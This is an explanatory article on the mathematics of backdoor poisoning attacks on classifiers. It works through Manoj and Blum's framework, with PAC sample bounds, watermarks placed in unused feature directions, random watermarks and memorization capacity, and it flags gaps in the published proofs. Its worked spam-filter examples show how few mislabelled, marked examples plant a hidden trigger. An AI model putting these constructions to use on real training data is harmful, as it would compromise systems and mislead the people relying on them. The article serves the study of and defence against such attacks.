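# Backdoor attacks on classifiers that provably succeed: the constructions and the conditions they need

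## What a backdoor attack is and what it takes to prove that one works

A backdoor attack on a machine-learning classifier is tampering that leaves the classifier accurate on ordinary inputs but makes it give a label of the attacker's choosing to inputs that carry a particular mark. For example, an attacker might target a spam filter that learns from e-mails labeled "spam" or "not spam". The attacker adds the same small mark, such as an invisible pixel or an odd character, to some ordinary spam, labels these messages "not spam" and adds them to the training set. The filter learns to associate the mark with "not spam", so most new spam that carries the mark gets through, while the filter still sorts unmarked mail correctly. Manoj and Blum (2021) use this example in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* to introduce their mathematical analysis of backdoor attacks. They point out that the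 filter has low error on both the tampered training set and clean test mail, so the user can't detect the attack from accuracy figures alone.

The mark in the example is the *watermark*, which many papers call a trigger or a patch. The *patch function* takes a message x and returns the marked message, patch(x). The *target label* t is the label the attacker wants marked messages to receive, here "not spam". The *true labeler* h* is the function that gives every input its correct label; for e-mail, this could be a careful human reader. The marked messages in the training set are *poisoned examples*. The *poison count* is the number of poisoned examples, and the *poison fraction* is that number divided by the size of the whole training set.

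Researchers demonstrated backdoor attacks in experiments before they proved that any would succeed. Manoj and Blum credit the first demonstration to BadNets, a 2017 paper by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg. An experiment shows that one attack worked on one dataset under one training procedure, whereas a proof covers every dataset and training procedure that meets its assumptions. A reader of the proof can also see which step uses each assumption. But the assumptions may fit few of the systems in use, so they deserve as much attention as the conclusion.

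### The learner and how much data it needs

Manoj and Blum consider classifiers that give each input one of two labels, +1 or −1. Inputs come from a probability distribution D, and the learner chooses a classifier from a fixed class H. A standard example of H is the class of linear classifiers, which multiply each feature of the input by a weight, add up the results and output the sign of the sum.

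They assume that the true labeler h* is in H and that each label covers between 1/50 and 49/50 of the data. The second assumption guarantees a supply of spam to put marks on, though their attack proofs never use the exact numbers. The learner uses *empirical risk minimization* (ERM), which means it picks any classifier in H that makes the fewest errors on the training set. Several classifiers often tie, so a theorem about ERM has to hold whichever of them the learner picks.

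How well a classifier's fit to its training set predicts its accuracy on new data depends on the *VC dimension* of the class H, the largest number of points that H can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers in d dimensions whose boundary passes through the origin, the VC dimension is d. A class with a large VC dimension can fit many patterns, including accidental ones, so it needs more data before a good fit is reliable evidence of accuracy.

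The precise statement is a bound from the theory of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. It applies to the *realizable* setting, in which some classifier in H labels all the data correctly. Suppose the number n of independent training examples satisfies

n ≥ (C/ε) · ( VC(H) · log(1/ε) + log(1/δ) ),

where C is a fixed constant. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, every classifier in H that makes no training errors will err on at most a fraction ε of new inputs from the same distribution. Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, traces the bound to work by Vapnik in 1982 and by Blumer and colleagues in 1989, and also gives a version with explicit constants: the error is at most

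(2/n) · ( VC(H) · log₂(2en/VC(H)) + log₂(2/δ) ).

For a class of VC dimension 10 and a failure probability δ of 1%, about 4,900 examples bring the error down to 5%.

Manoj and Blum leave out the factor log(1/ε). They give sample sizes of order (1/ε)(VC(H) + log(1/δ)), as does Manoj (2025) in *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science*, the doctoral thesis that restates the framework. For an arbitrary ERM learner, that is too few in the worst case. Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy (2024), in *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning*, recall that for some classes and distributions, any learner that must output a member of H needs the extra factor. The learners known to avoid it take votes. Hanneke's takes a majority vote among classifiers trained on overlapping parts of the data, and *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner* (2022) proves that bagging, an older voting method based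 on random resampling, does equally well. The omission doesn't invalidate the attack theorems, but the attacker may need more poisoned examples than the stated formula suggests. At ε = 0.01, the natural logarithm of 1/ε is about 4.6, so the term with the VC dimension grows by roughly that factor, constants aside.

### What the attacker may do and what counts as success

The game starts with a fixed input space, distribution D, true labeler h* and set of permitted patch functions, all known to the attacker. The learner knows the input space and the set of permitted patch functions, and can draw labelled examples from D, but doesn't know h* or which patch function the attacker has picked. In the spam case, the filter's designer may know that attackers add odd characters to e-mails but not know which character to look for.

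The attacker then chooses a patch function and a poison count m, draws m random inputs whose true label differs from t, applies the watermark, labels them all t and adds them to the training set. In their conference slides, Manoj and Blum stress that these powers are limited. The attacker can't change the clean examples, can add only typical inputs with a watermark on top, and must succeed however much clean data the learner draws.

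Success, which they define as "Problem 2" in the paper, has three conditions:

1. Every poisoned example carries the wrong label. It has the form (patch(x), t), and the true label of patch(x) is not t.
2. Some classifier in H makes no errors on the clean and poisoned data together.
3. With probability at least 1 − δ, the classifier that ERM returns gives the label t to at least a fraction 1 − ε_adv of watermarked inputs whose original label was not t.

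Written out, and with ĥ for the learned classifier, the third condition is

Pr[ ĥ(patch(x)) = t ] ≥ 1 − ε_adv, for x drawn from D given that h*(x) ≠ t.

ε_adv is the share of marked spam that the filter still catches. The condition is demanding because it covers the whole class of spam. Manoj and Blum contrast it with earlier theoretical work on backdoors in federated learning (training spread over many participants), where the attacker targets only unusual inputs.

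Their slides contain an example small enough to check by hand. Inputs are three bits, and the third is always 0 in the clean data. The class H consists of decision lists, which are chains of rules of the form "if this bit is set, give that label; otherwise go to the next rule". In an e-mail version, the first bit records whether a message contains a link, the second whether the recipient knows the sender, and the third whether the message carries the mark. Suppose that a message is spam exactly when it has a link and an unknown sender, whether or not it carries the mark. The attacker adds one poisoned example, a marked message with a link and an unknown sender, labeled "not spam". The first condition holds because that label is wrong. The second holds because a decision list that begins "if the mark is present, not spam" and otherwise follows h* fits both the clean data and the poisoned example.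 The third holds because the poisoned example is the only possible marked spam message, so adding it once guarantees that any classifier with no training errors will let that message through.

Real mail has far too many possible messages for that. The attacker needs the filter to accept marked spam it has never seen, and the PAC bound covers this step from training messages to unseen ones. The second condition makes zero training error attainable, so ERM attains it, and any classifier it returns makes no errors on either the clean or the poisoned part of the training set. The clean part is a random sample of ordinary mail and the poisoned part is a random sample of marked spam, so the bound applies to each part separately.

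The attacker's success therefore depends on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the training set. In the numerical example above, 4,900 poisoned examples give the attacker a 95% success rate whether the learner has ten thousand clean messages or a million, even though in the second case they make up less than half a percent of the training set.

The argument needs the assumption that h* belongs to H, because without it there may be no classifier in H with zero training error. A learner that has to make some errors anyway could choose a classifier that gets every poisoned example wrong, which would lower training accuracy by half a percent. It might well do so if that classifier fits the clean data a little better. An attack could still succeed under those conditions, but this proof wouldn't show it.

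The definition's three conditions do not include accuracy on ordinary mail. That accuracy follows from the PAC bound on the clean part, and only if the learner has enough clean data. With very little, an attack could count as a success against a filter that is bad at everything. Problem 2 applies the probability 1 − δ to the draw of the clean data, but the argument also needs it for the draw of the poisoned data, since an unlucky batch of marked spam could teach the filter too little. Manoj and Blum's general theorem does apply it to the poisoned data.

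### Why the watermark must leave the true label alone

For the attack to count, the patch function has to leave a message that is still spam, so that "not spam" is an error. If the patch replaced the advertisement with a friendly note about lunch, a filter that passed the result would be right. The definition allows a visible watermark as long as it is innocuous, meaning that it doesn't change whether the message is spam.

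Manoj and Blum distinguish two strengths of this requirement. A patch function is *fully consistent* with h* if h*(patch(x)) = h*(x) for every input x in the space, including inputs that never occur. It is *consistent on the data* if the equation holds with probability 1 for inputs drawn from D. (They also define a looser version that allows a fraction β of exceptions, then set β to zero for the rest of the paper.)

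Linear classifiers show the difference. Let inputs be points in the plane, and let the true label be the sign of the first coordinate, so that the decision boundary is the vertical axis. Suppose every data point has a first coordinate of at least 1 or at most −1, with some points exactly at 1. The *margin*, which is the distance γ from the boundary to the nearest data point, is then 1. Now consider watermarks that add a fixed vector η to the input:

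- η = (0, 5) moves points parallel to the boundary. No point anywhere changes sides, so the patch function is fully consistent, even though the shift is five times the margin.
- η = (−0.5, 0) moves points towards the boundary from the right. A data point at (1, 0) lands on (0.5, 0) and keeps its label. A point at (0.2, 0), where no data lie, lands on (−0.3, 0) and changes its label. The patch function is consistent on the data but not fully consistent.

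Any shift shorter than γ, in any direction, is consistent on the data. This weaker requirement is enough for the theorems because the attacker marks only inputs drawn from D, and the third success condition concerns only those inputs. Requiring full consistency would rule out many short watermarks because of inputs that are never sent.

A marked message usually lies outside the clean data, and the backdoored filter may agree with the true labeler h* on all of the clean data. In that case, no sample the learner draws from D can distinguish them. The filter is wrong about marked spam only because we assume that h* is correct there too. This assumption is hard to dispute for e-mail, since a person who reads spam with an odd character in it still sees spam. For an abstract distribution in a theorem, it is a modelling choice, and it's worth checking how each construction makes it.

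### Five assumptions to check

Any proof that a backdoor attack succeeds depends on assumptions about the watermark, the labels, the data, the learner and the attacker's knowledge. The watermark must at least be consistent. A theorem may also limit the watermark's size or direction, or allow it to differ from one input to the next.

Manoj and Blum's first condition requires the poisoned examples to carry the wrong label, which makes theirs a *dirty-label attack*. In a *clean-label attack*, the learner comes to associate the watermark with the target label even though every poisoned example is labelled correctly. Manoj and Blum acknowledge that clean-label attacks are harder to detect. In the spam example, someone who opens a poisoned message finds an advertisement labelled "not spam" and may become suspicious, whereas a clean-label attack leaves no such mismatch. Clean-label attacks fail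 the first condition of Problem 2 by definition, so proving that one works requires a different definition of success.

The data assumptions include that the true labeler belongs to H, but they usually go further, because this alone does not guarantee the second success condition. H must also contain a classifier that is right on ordinary inputs and wrong on watermarked ones, and whether it does depends on where the data lie. Manoj and Blum measure how far H allows this with a quantity they call memorization capacity.

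ERM over a class of finite VC dimension is convenient for proofs but poorly describes how people train neural networks. Manoj and Blum acknowledge in a footnote that VC arguments do not explain why neural networks generalize to unseen data. A theorem that relies on the PAC bound therefore doesn't automatically apply to neural networks, even if backdoor attacks on them work well in experiments.

The basic model's least realistic assumption seems to be how much the attacker knows. A spammer knows a lot about spam, but is unlikely to know the full distribution of other people's mail or the exact rule that separates the two classes. How much of this knowledge an attack uses varies by theorem. For linear classifiers with many more dimensions than the data occupy, Manoj and Blum prove that the attacker can choose the watermark at random, without knowing where the data lie.

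## A watermark in a direction the data does not use

A spam filter may use a feature that is zero for every ordinary message, such as the number of times a certain odd character appears. The weight on this feature has no effect on how the filter classifies ordinary mail, so training on ordinary mail doesn't determine the weight. An attacker can influence it by adding training messages in which the feature isn't zero. Manoj and Blum prove in Theorem 3 that such an attack succeeds if the watermark meets three conditions. The theorem covers linear classifiers and any others that take the sign of a weighted sum of features.

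### An example with four points

Let inputs be points in three-dimensional space. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of the coordinates, called its *score*, and outputs the score's sign. The true labeler h* has weights (1, 0, 0), so it returns the sign of the first coordinate. The clean data consist of four equally likely points: (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0) with the label +, and (−1, 0, 0) and (−2, 1, 0) with the label −. The third coordinate is zero at all four points, which makes it an *unused direction*.

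The watermark adds the vector η = (0, 0, 0.5), and the target label is +. The attacker watermarks the two negative points and labels them +. The table gives the score of each training example under the true weights and under weights that differ from them only in the unused direction.

| Training example | Label | Score with (1, 0, 0) | Score with (1, 0, c) | Score with (1, 0, 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
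| (1, 1, 0) | + | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, −1, 0) | + | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (−1, 0, 0) | − | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| (−2, 1, 0) | − | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| (−1, 0, 0.5), poisoned | + | −1 | −1 + 0.5c | 3 |
| (−2, 1, 0.5), poisoned | + | −2 | −2 + 0.5c | 2 |

The value of c does not affect the scores of the clean points. The poisoned point (−1, 0, 0.5) has a positive score when c is above 2, and (−2, 1, 0.5) has one when c is above 4. Any c above 4 therefore gives a classifier with no training errors.

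ERM may return any classifier that makes no training errors, including one whose second weight isn't zero. Let the weights be (a, b, c). The clean points require a to be positive and b to lie strictly between −a and a. The poisoned point (−2, 1, 0.5) requires c > 4a − 2b. Because b is less than a, 4a − 2b is more than 2a, so c > 2a, which is the condition the poisoned point (−1, 0, 0.5) requires. So every classifier that fits the clean points and (−2, 1, 0.5) gives the target label to both watermarked negatives.

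In the attack as Manoj and Blum define it, the attacker draws the negatives at random, so the draws may all miss (−2, 1, 0). If every draw is (−1, 0, 0), ERM might return the weights (1, 0, 3), which give (−2, 1, 0.5) a score of −0.5 and therefore its correct label, so the attack fails on that point. The chance that m draws all miss (−2, 1, 0) is 1/2^m, which is below 1% with seven poisoned examples.

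### The theorem for general features

Theorem 3 replaces the three coordinates with any finite list of features v_1, …, v_k. A feature is any function that turns an input into a number, such as a word count or the product of two pixel values. Each classifier in H gives every feature a weight and outputs the sign of the total. Let U be the set of used features, so that every feature outside U is zero on all clean data. The true labeler h* returns the sign of the true score

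v*(x) = Σ a_i · v_i(x), summed over the features i in U.

Using this formula in the theorem means assuming that h* is also correct on watermarked inputs. Manoj and Blum derive the formula from the fact that the other features are zero on the data, but this only shows that the formula is correct on the data. If the unused feature recorded that the recipient had asked for the message, a filter that let such messages through would be correct, and there would be no attack.

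The theorem places three conditions on the patch function, each of which must hold with probability 1 for an input x drawn from D:

1. The used features keep their values, so v_i(patch(x)) = v_i(x) for every i in U.
2. At least one unused feature j becomes nonzero, so v_j(patch(x)) ≠ 0.
3. Each feature has a constant sign on watermarked inputs, meaning that it is never negative or never positive.

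Suppose that the learner draws n clean examples and the attacker adds m poisoned ones, with

n of order (1/ε_clean) · ( VC(H) + log(1/δ) ) or more, and

m of order (1/ε_adv) · ( VC(H) + log(1/δ) ) or more.

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, ERM returns a classifier that meets the success conditions of Problem 2 and errs on at most a fraction ε_clean of ordinary inputs. As in the basic framework, both counts omit the logarithmic factor that an arbitrary ERM learner may need.

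The condition on used features ensures that the true score, and therefore the true label, stays the same, so the attacker's label is wrong, as Problem 2 requires. The learner can use the nonzero unused feature to tell watermarked inputs from clean ones.

Because the watermark has the same sign on every input, a single weight can push all of them towards the target label. If the watermark set the third coordinate to 0.5 on some inputs and −0.5 on others, a positive weight on that coordinate would push the first group towards the target label and the second group away from it.

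As printed, the sign condition covers every feature, which cannot be what Manoj and Blum meant. The used features keep their values, so the condition would forbid any of them from taking both signs on clean data, yet the first coordinate in the example takes both. The proof needs a constant sign only for the one unused feature that carries the backdoor, and when Manoj and Blum apply the theorem to linear classifiers, they check the condition only for unused features.

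The setup contains a similar slip. It describes the features as an orthonormal basis and defines the inner product of two features as the average of their product over the data. A feature that is zero on all the data has length zero under that definition, so it can't belong to an orthonormal basis. The slip doesn't affect the proof, which uses only the fact that H contains the sign of every weighted sum of the features.

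### Building a classifier that fits both kinds of data

The proof has to show that some classifier in H fits the clean and poisoned examples together. Manoj and Blum build one by keeping the true weights and adding a large weight on the unused feature j. If v_j is negative on watermarked inputs, replace it with −v_j, so that it is positive. Let μ be the smallest value of v_j among the poisoned examples, and let R be the largest size of the true score, ignoring its sign. The new score is

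v*(x) + t · (2R/μ) · v_j(x), where t is +1 or −1.

On a clean input, v_j(x) is zero, so the second term vanishes and the classifier agrees with h*.

On a poisoned example, the used features keep their old values, so the first term is still the true score of the original input and lies between −R and R. Since v_j is at least μ, the second term has the sign of t and a size of at least 2R. The total therefore has the sign of t, as the attacker wants. In the four-point example, R is 2 and μ is 0.5, so the weight is 2 · 2/0.5 = 8. Any factor above 1 would work in place of the leading 2, so every c above 4 works.

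Manoj and Blum define R as the largest true score among the *clean training examples*, but they apply it to the originals of the poisoned examples, which the attacker draws separately, so R can be too small. For example, if the learner's clean sample lacks the point (−2, 1, 0), then R is 1, the formula gives the weight 4, and the poisoned point (−2, 1, 0.5) gets a score of exactly zero, which puts it on the boundary. Taking the maximum over the originals of the poisoned examples instead fixes this, and the extra weight then doesn't depend on the clean sample.

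The classifier only needs to succeed on the watermarked inputs in the training set, not on every possible one. This matters when the watermark varies in strength, for example if it raises the unused feature by a random amount between 0 and 1. Whatever weight the classifier puts on the feature, some possible watermarks will be too faint to change the label. But the training set contains finitely many poisoned examples, so the faintest has some positive strength μ, and a weight of 2R/μ is enough to change the label on all of them.

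The watermark may also change the used features, provided that it preserves the true label and the unused feature can outweigh the true score of the watermarked point. Suppose the data lie on the circle of radius 1 in the plane, h* returns the sign of x₁, and H consists of signs of quadratic polynomials. The data spread in every direction of the plane, but the feature x₁² + x₂² − 1 is zero on all of them. Both x₁ and x₂ are used features, so a patch function that preserves them changes nothing, and Theorem 3 does not apply. But a watermark that moves every point 10% further from the centre would work. It preserves the sign of x₁, raises the unused feature from 0 to 0.21, and keeps the true score x₁ at most 1.1 in absolute value. The sign of x₁ + c(x₁² + x₂² − 1) matches h* on clean points for every c, and is positive on every watermarked point once 0.21c exceeds 1.1.

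### Why the poison count matters and the fraction does not

ERM may return a different classifier from the one just built, so the proof ends by applying the PAC bound separately to the clean and poisoned examples, as in the basic framework. The bound for the poisoned examples depends on their number m but not on n, so the poison fraction does not affect it.

If each bound fails with probability at most δ, both hold with probability at least 1 − 2δ. Replacing δ with δ/2 gives the 1 − δ in the theorem and barely increases the sample sizes, because they depend on δ only through the logarithm of 1/δ.

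The four-point example shows why extra clean data don't help the learner. A second copy of (1, 1, 0) rules out no classifier that the first copy allowed. Even with a billion clean examples at those four points, every classifier without training errors would still have a backdoor, as long as the attacker's seven or so draws include (−2, 1, 0). In general, more clean data can only shrink the set from which ERM chooses. The set never becomes empty, because the classifier built above agrees with h* on all clean data. The PAC bound already covers every classifier that fits the poisoned examples, so it covers whichever one ERM chooses.

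For three weights, a 95% success rate and a failure probability of 1%, the bound gives a poison count of about 1,700. The attacker needs far fewer in the four-point example because that example has only two possible watermarked inputs, while the bound has to hold for every distribution.

Some other analyses do involve the poison fraction, ρ. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) describes a bound by Wang and colleagues on the error for watermarked inputs that grows in proportion to 1/ρ. A factor like this arises when the analysis starts from the error r on a mixture of clean and poisoned inputs. Watermarked inputs are a share ρ of the mixture, so if all the errors fall on them, their error rate is r/ρ.

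The two approaches agree in the setting of Theorem 3. With N training examples in total, ρ equals m/N and the error r of ERM shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N, so r/ρ is roughly proportional to 1/m. But if the learner can't get below some fixed error, r stops shrinking as N grows while ρ continues to fall, and r/ρ no longer guarantees anything.

The number of poisoned messages must also grow in proportion to the training set if the watermark's feature is rare in clean data rather than absent. Suppose one message in 10,000 is ordinary spam that happens to contain the watermark's odd character, and the learner has a million clean messages. About 100 of them carry the mark and the label "spam". A filter that lets marked spam through gets those 100 wrong, while a filter that follows h* gets the m poisoned messages wrong. Between these two filters, ERM selects the one with the backdoor only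 if m is more than about 100. With ten million clean messages, m would have to exceed about 1,000.

### What the wrong labels do in the proof

The wrong labels force ERM to use the watermark. Suppose the attacker instead watermarked the two positive points in the example and kept their correct label, +. The poisoned examples would be (1, 1, 0.5) and (1, −1, 0.5), and the true weights (1, 0, 0) would fit the whole training set. So would (1, 0, 8), which has the backdoor, and (1, 0, −1), which pushes watermarked inputs slightly away from the target label. ERM could return any of them, so the attack's success could not be proved from ERM alone. With wrong labels, the true weights make errors on the poisoned examples, and only classifiers that respond to the watermark have zero training error.

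Mislabeling also lets the attacker poison the training set with the same kind of input the attack will later use. Because the poisoned messages are spam with the mark, the PAC bound applies to future spam with the mark. If they were instead correctly labeled personal messages with the mark, the bound would only guarantee that the filter accepts marked personal messages, which it should do anyway.

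### Linear classifiers

Corollary 4 applies Theorem 3 to linear classifiers in d dimensions whose boundary passes through the origin. The clean data lie in a subspace of s dimensions, where s < d. Manoj and Blum write each point as Az, where A is a d × s matrix and z is a list of s numbers. The watermark adds a fixed nonzero vector η that is perpendicular to the subspace. The sample sizes are the same as in Theorem 3.

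To derive the corollary, choose new coordinate axes for the space. Put s perpendicular axes inside the data subspace, one axis along η, and the remaining axes perpendicular to all of these. The coordinates are the features of Theorem 3, and the first s are the used ones. Adding η leaves those s coordinates alone and raises the coordinate along η from zero to ‖η‖, the length of η. The rise is the same for every input, so the sign is constant and all three conditions hold. (Manoj and Blum allow any axes outside the data subspace and claim that η has a nonzero component along each of them. That is false for some choices, but a single axis along η is all the proof needs.)

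If w* denotes the true weights, which lie in the data subspace, the fitting classifier has the weights

w* + t · (2R/‖η‖²) · η.

In the four-point example, 2R is 4 and ‖η‖² is 0.25, so the formula adds 16 times (0, 0, 0.5) to (1, 0, 0). The result is (1, 0, 8), as before.

An unused direction can be a combination of the original features. If two features always have equal values in clean mail, their difference is always zero, even though neither feature is always zero. A watermark that raises one and lowers the other by the same amount is then perpendicular to the data.

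The watermark can also be as faint as the attacker likes. If η were (0, 0, 0.005), the weight on the third coordinate would have to exceed 400 instead of 4. The theorem would still hold, because ERM counts only training errors and puts no limit on the weights. A learner that does limit its weights may be unable to fit a faint watermark.

### A watermark chosen at random

Manoj and Blum show in Theorem 5 that the attacker does not need to know which subspace the data occupy if the data have low dimension s in a space of high dimension d. Instead of picking a vector perpendicular to the data, which apparently requires this knowledge, the attacker draws η at random from all vectors of length 1. If the true labeler has margin γ and d is at least of order s · log(s/δ)/γ², the attack succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ, given enough clean and poisoned examples.

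A random vector in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to any fixed subspace of low dimension. The squared coordinates of η sum to 1 and all axes are equivalent, so each squared coordinate is 1/d on average. The projection of η onto the data subspace has s coordinates, so its squared length is s/d on average and its length is typically about √(s/d). With s = 20 and d = 10,000, that is about 0.045. The perpendicular part of η has a length of about 0.999, so nearly all of the watermark lies in unused directions. Only about one draw in a hundred has a projection longer than 0.061.

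The projection moves inputs within the data subspace and could carry them across the true boundary, but no data point can cross if the projection is shorter than the margin γ. Manoj and Blum keep it below γ by bounding its component along each of s perpendicular axes by γ/√s. All s bounds must hold at once, and the chance that one fails grows with s, which is why the condition contains the logarithm of s/δ.

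In his thesis, Manoj bounds the length of the whole projection in one step, which weakens the requirement to d of order (s + log(1/δ))/γ². With s = 20, δ = 1%, a margin γ of 0.1 and the unspecified constants set to 1, the original condition requires about 15,200 dimensions and the weaker one about 2,500.

Even the later condition is stronger than this attack needs. A bound on the whole projection limits movement towards every possible boundary, but the attack only has to avoid crossing the boundary of the one true labeler, which is fixed before the attacker draws η. Only the component of η along w* can move a point towards that boundary, and its typical size is 1/√d, or 0.01 in the example with 10,000 dimensions. An attacker who knows the margin γ could also use a random vector shorter than γ, which can't carry a data point across the boundary whatever its direction, so the only requirement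 on d would be d > s. High dimension helps the attacker mainly by allowing a watermark longer than the margin.

#### The missing step for a nearly perpendicular watermark

Manoj and Blum show that a random watermark preserves the true labels, then cite Corollary 4 to finish the proof. But that corollary assumes an exactly perpendicular watermark, and a random η is only nearly perpendicular. The proof in Manoj's thesis includes the same step.

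A backdoored classifier can misclassify clean points if the watermark has a component in a direction where the data vary. In the four-point example, change the watermark to η = (0, 0.2, 0.5), so that it has a component in the second coordinate, where the data vary. Adding this watermark does not change the true labels, which depend only on the first coordinate. The corollary's formula adds (4/0.29) · η to the true weights and gives roughly (1, 2.76, 6.90). This classifier gives the clean point (1, −1, 0) a score of −1.76 and the clean point (−2, 1, 0) a score of 0.76, so it gets two of the four clean points wrong.

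The remedy is to put the extra weight on the perpendicular part of η alone. Write η = p + q, where p is the projection onto the data subspace and q is perpendicular to it. In the example, p is (0, 0.2, 0) and q is (0, 0, 0.5). Use the weights

w* + t · (2R/‖q‖²) · q,

where w* has length 1 and lies in the data subspace. Clean inputs are perpendicular to q, so they keep their true scores. For a watermarked input x + η, the score is the sum of three terms:

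- the true score of x, whose size is at most R;
- the effect of p on the true score, whose size is less than γ because p is shorter than γ;
- the backdoor term, which is exactly t · 2R.

Every data point is at least γ from the boundary, so γ is at most R. The first two terms therefore sum to less than 2R in absolute value, and the total has the sign of t. In the example, the weights are again (1, 0, 8). The clean scores don't change, and the poisoned points (−1, 0.2, 0.5) and (−2, 1.2, 0.5) get scores of 3 and 2. For a classifier that fits all the training data, the rest of the argument is the same as in Theorem 3.

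The attacker does not need to calculate p or q. They appear only in the proof that a fitting classifier exists, and ERM finds one without the attacker's help.

#### How many poisoned examples a random watermark needs

High dimension makes the watermark easy to choose, but it also inflates the poison count in the theorem, because VC(H) is d for linear classifiers through the origin. Peinemann and colleagues restate the count with d + 1, the VC dimension of linear classifiers whose boundary can lie anywhere, and note that the number can be very large. For d = 10,000, a 95% success rate and a failure probability of 1%, the PAC bound with explicit constants gives about 4.5 million poisoned examples. (In the statement of Theorem 5, the poison count contains ε_clean where the argument calls for ε_adv.)

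Most of those poisoned examples are unnecessary, because the PAC bound depends only on how H can label inputs that actually occur. All watermarked inputs lie in a copy of the data subspace shifted by η. On that set, a linear classifier in d dimensions behaves like one in s dimensions whose boundary can lie anywhere, so the relevant VC dimension is s + 1. With s = 20, the same bound gives about 9,800 poisoned examples, regardless of d. Under other assumptions, Peinemann and colleagues prove that one sufficiently large poisoned example is enough against linear classifiers that minimize a different training loss.

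#### What the attacker still has to know

Under Theorem 5, the attacker does not need to know the data subspace, but still needs m random inputs from outside the target class to watermark. If those inputs vary in all s directions that the data use, any s of them in general position determine the subspace. With s = 20, an attacker who has thousands of spam messages can use 20 of them to calculate a watermark exactly perpendicular to the subspace. The main practical benefit of a random watermark is therefore that the attacker can choose it before collecting any data.

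## The general condition: room to memorize inputs outside the data

An unused direction helps the attacker because the learner can put any weight on it without changing the label of any clean input. A class of classifiers can have the same freedom even if it has no weights or directions. Manoj and Blum measure this freedom with *memorization capacity*, the number of sets of inputs that a class can label arbitrarily while still agreeing with the true labeler h* on the data. They prove that a capacity of at least 1 makes a backdoor attack possible. They also state that a capacity of 0 makes one impossible, but this claim has counterexamples.

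### Counting the sets a class can memorize

Fix a class H, a data distribution D and a true labeler h*. Take k nonempty sets of inputs, X_1, …, X_k, no two of which share a point. The class can memorize them if, for every choice of labels b_1, …, b_k from +1 and −1, it contains a classifier ĥ with two properties:

1. ĥ(x) = b_i for every x in X_i, for each i from 1 to k.
2. Pr[ĥ(x) = h*(x)] = 1 for x drawn from D.

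The memorization capacity is the largest k for which such sets exist. Manoj and Blum write mcap(h*, H, C) for the capacity when the sets must come from a family C, such as those a watermark can produce.

For example, suppose two odd characters never appear in ordinary mail. Let X_1 be the messages that contain the first character but not the second, and X_2 those that contain the second but not the first. A class of spam filters can memorize both sets if it contains four filters that treat ordinary mail identically but differ on X_1 and X_2: one accepts both sets, one rejects both, one accepts only X_1, and one accepts only X_2.

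The sets always have probability zero, although the definition doesn't explicitly require it. One classifier labels all of X_1 as +1 and another labels all of it as −1. Both agree with h* with probability 1, so they agree with each other with probability 1. Since they disagree everywhere on X_1, X_1 must have probability zero.

The capacity lies between 0 and the VC dimension (Lemma 8). To prove the upper bound, we pick one point from each of the k sets. The 2^k classifiers in the definition label these points in every possible way, so the VC dimension is at least k.

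Capacity can be much smaller than the VC dimension or equal to it. If inputs are strings of three bits and all eight strings occur in the data, no nonempty set has probability zero, so the capacity is 0 for every class. Manoj and Blum give an example where the two are equal. They put all the data at the origin of d-dimensional space, with the label +1, and count a score of zero as positive. Every linear classifier through the origin then labels the data correctly. The weights (b_1, …, b_d) give the d unit points on the axes the labels b_1, …, b_d, whatever those labels are, so the capacity is d, the same as the VC dimension.

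### A capacity of 1 is enough for an attack

The *watermarked set* of a patch function contains the watermarked versions of all inputs outside the target class. In symbols, it is patch(Supp(D | h*(x) ≠ t)), where Supp is the support, the region where the data lie. Let C be the family of watermarked sets of all permitted patch functions. By Theorem 9, if mcap(h*, H, C) is at least 1, the attacker can choose a patch function and succeed with a number of poisoned examples of the same order as in Theorem 3, regardless of how much clean data the learner has.

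The proof follows that of Theorem 3 but doesn't have to construct the backdoored classifier. The capacity condition guarantees that H contains a classifier ĥ that gives the target label to the whole watermarked set and agrees with h* on clean data with probability 1.

The attack uses only one of the two labelings in the definition. If the watermark preserves the label throughout the support, h* produces the other, in which the watermarked set keeps its true label. The condition then holds if H contains a classifier that is correct on the data and gives every watermarked input the target label.

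Theorem 9 assumes that the learner can find a classifier with no training errors, which may be computationally infeasible for large classes. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) makes this computational restriction explicit by describing the watermark as a yes-or-no test on inputs and considering tests that the attacker can install by training a neural network of polynomial size.

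#### Several watermarks at once

Theorem 25 extends the result to k watermarks, each with its own target label t_i. If the capacity is at least k, one classifier can label the i-th watermarked set t_i for every i while agreeing with h* on clean data. The PAC bound must hold for k + 1 samples, one clean and k poisoned. If each is allowed a failure probability of δ/(k + 1), log(k/δ) replaces log(1/δ) in the number of poisoned examples per watermark. For 100 watermarks, this adds only about 4.6 to a term that also contains VC(H).

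Linear classifiers have a large capacity when the data occupy few dimensions. If the data lie in a bounded part of an s-dimensional subspace of R^d, there are d − s perpendicular unit vectors v_1, …, v_(d−s) outside the subspace. Let the i-th watermark add η_i · v_i to an input, and let R be the largest size of the true score. The weights

w* + 2R · Σ (t_i / η_i) · v_i

leave every clean score unchanged and add 2R · t_j to the score of an input with watermark j, which is enough to give it the sign of t_j. The target labels are arbitrary, so the capacity is at least d − s. With 20-dimensional data in 10,000 dimensions, there is room for at least 9,980 watermarks.

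The theorem covers inputs with one watermark each. If an input carries two watermarks with opposite targets, the terms 2R and −2R cancel, and this classifier gives the input its original label.

As printed, Theorem 25 lets the attacker choose the target labels first, but its capacity condition pools the watermarked sets for both targets. Suppose the only permitted watermark alters spam and leaves personal mail unchanged. The marked spam can then make the capacity 1, but the attacker cannot make the filter reject personal mail. The k memorizable sets therefore have to match the chosen targets. Theorem 9 avoids this problem because it fixes one target before defining the family of sets.

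### What a capacity of 0 rules out

Theorem 10 is the converse. If mcap(h*, H, C) is 0, no attack meets the conditions of Problem 2. Manoj and Blum argue by contradiction. They assume that an attack with watermarked set X succeeds for all ε_clean, ε_adv and δ, however small.

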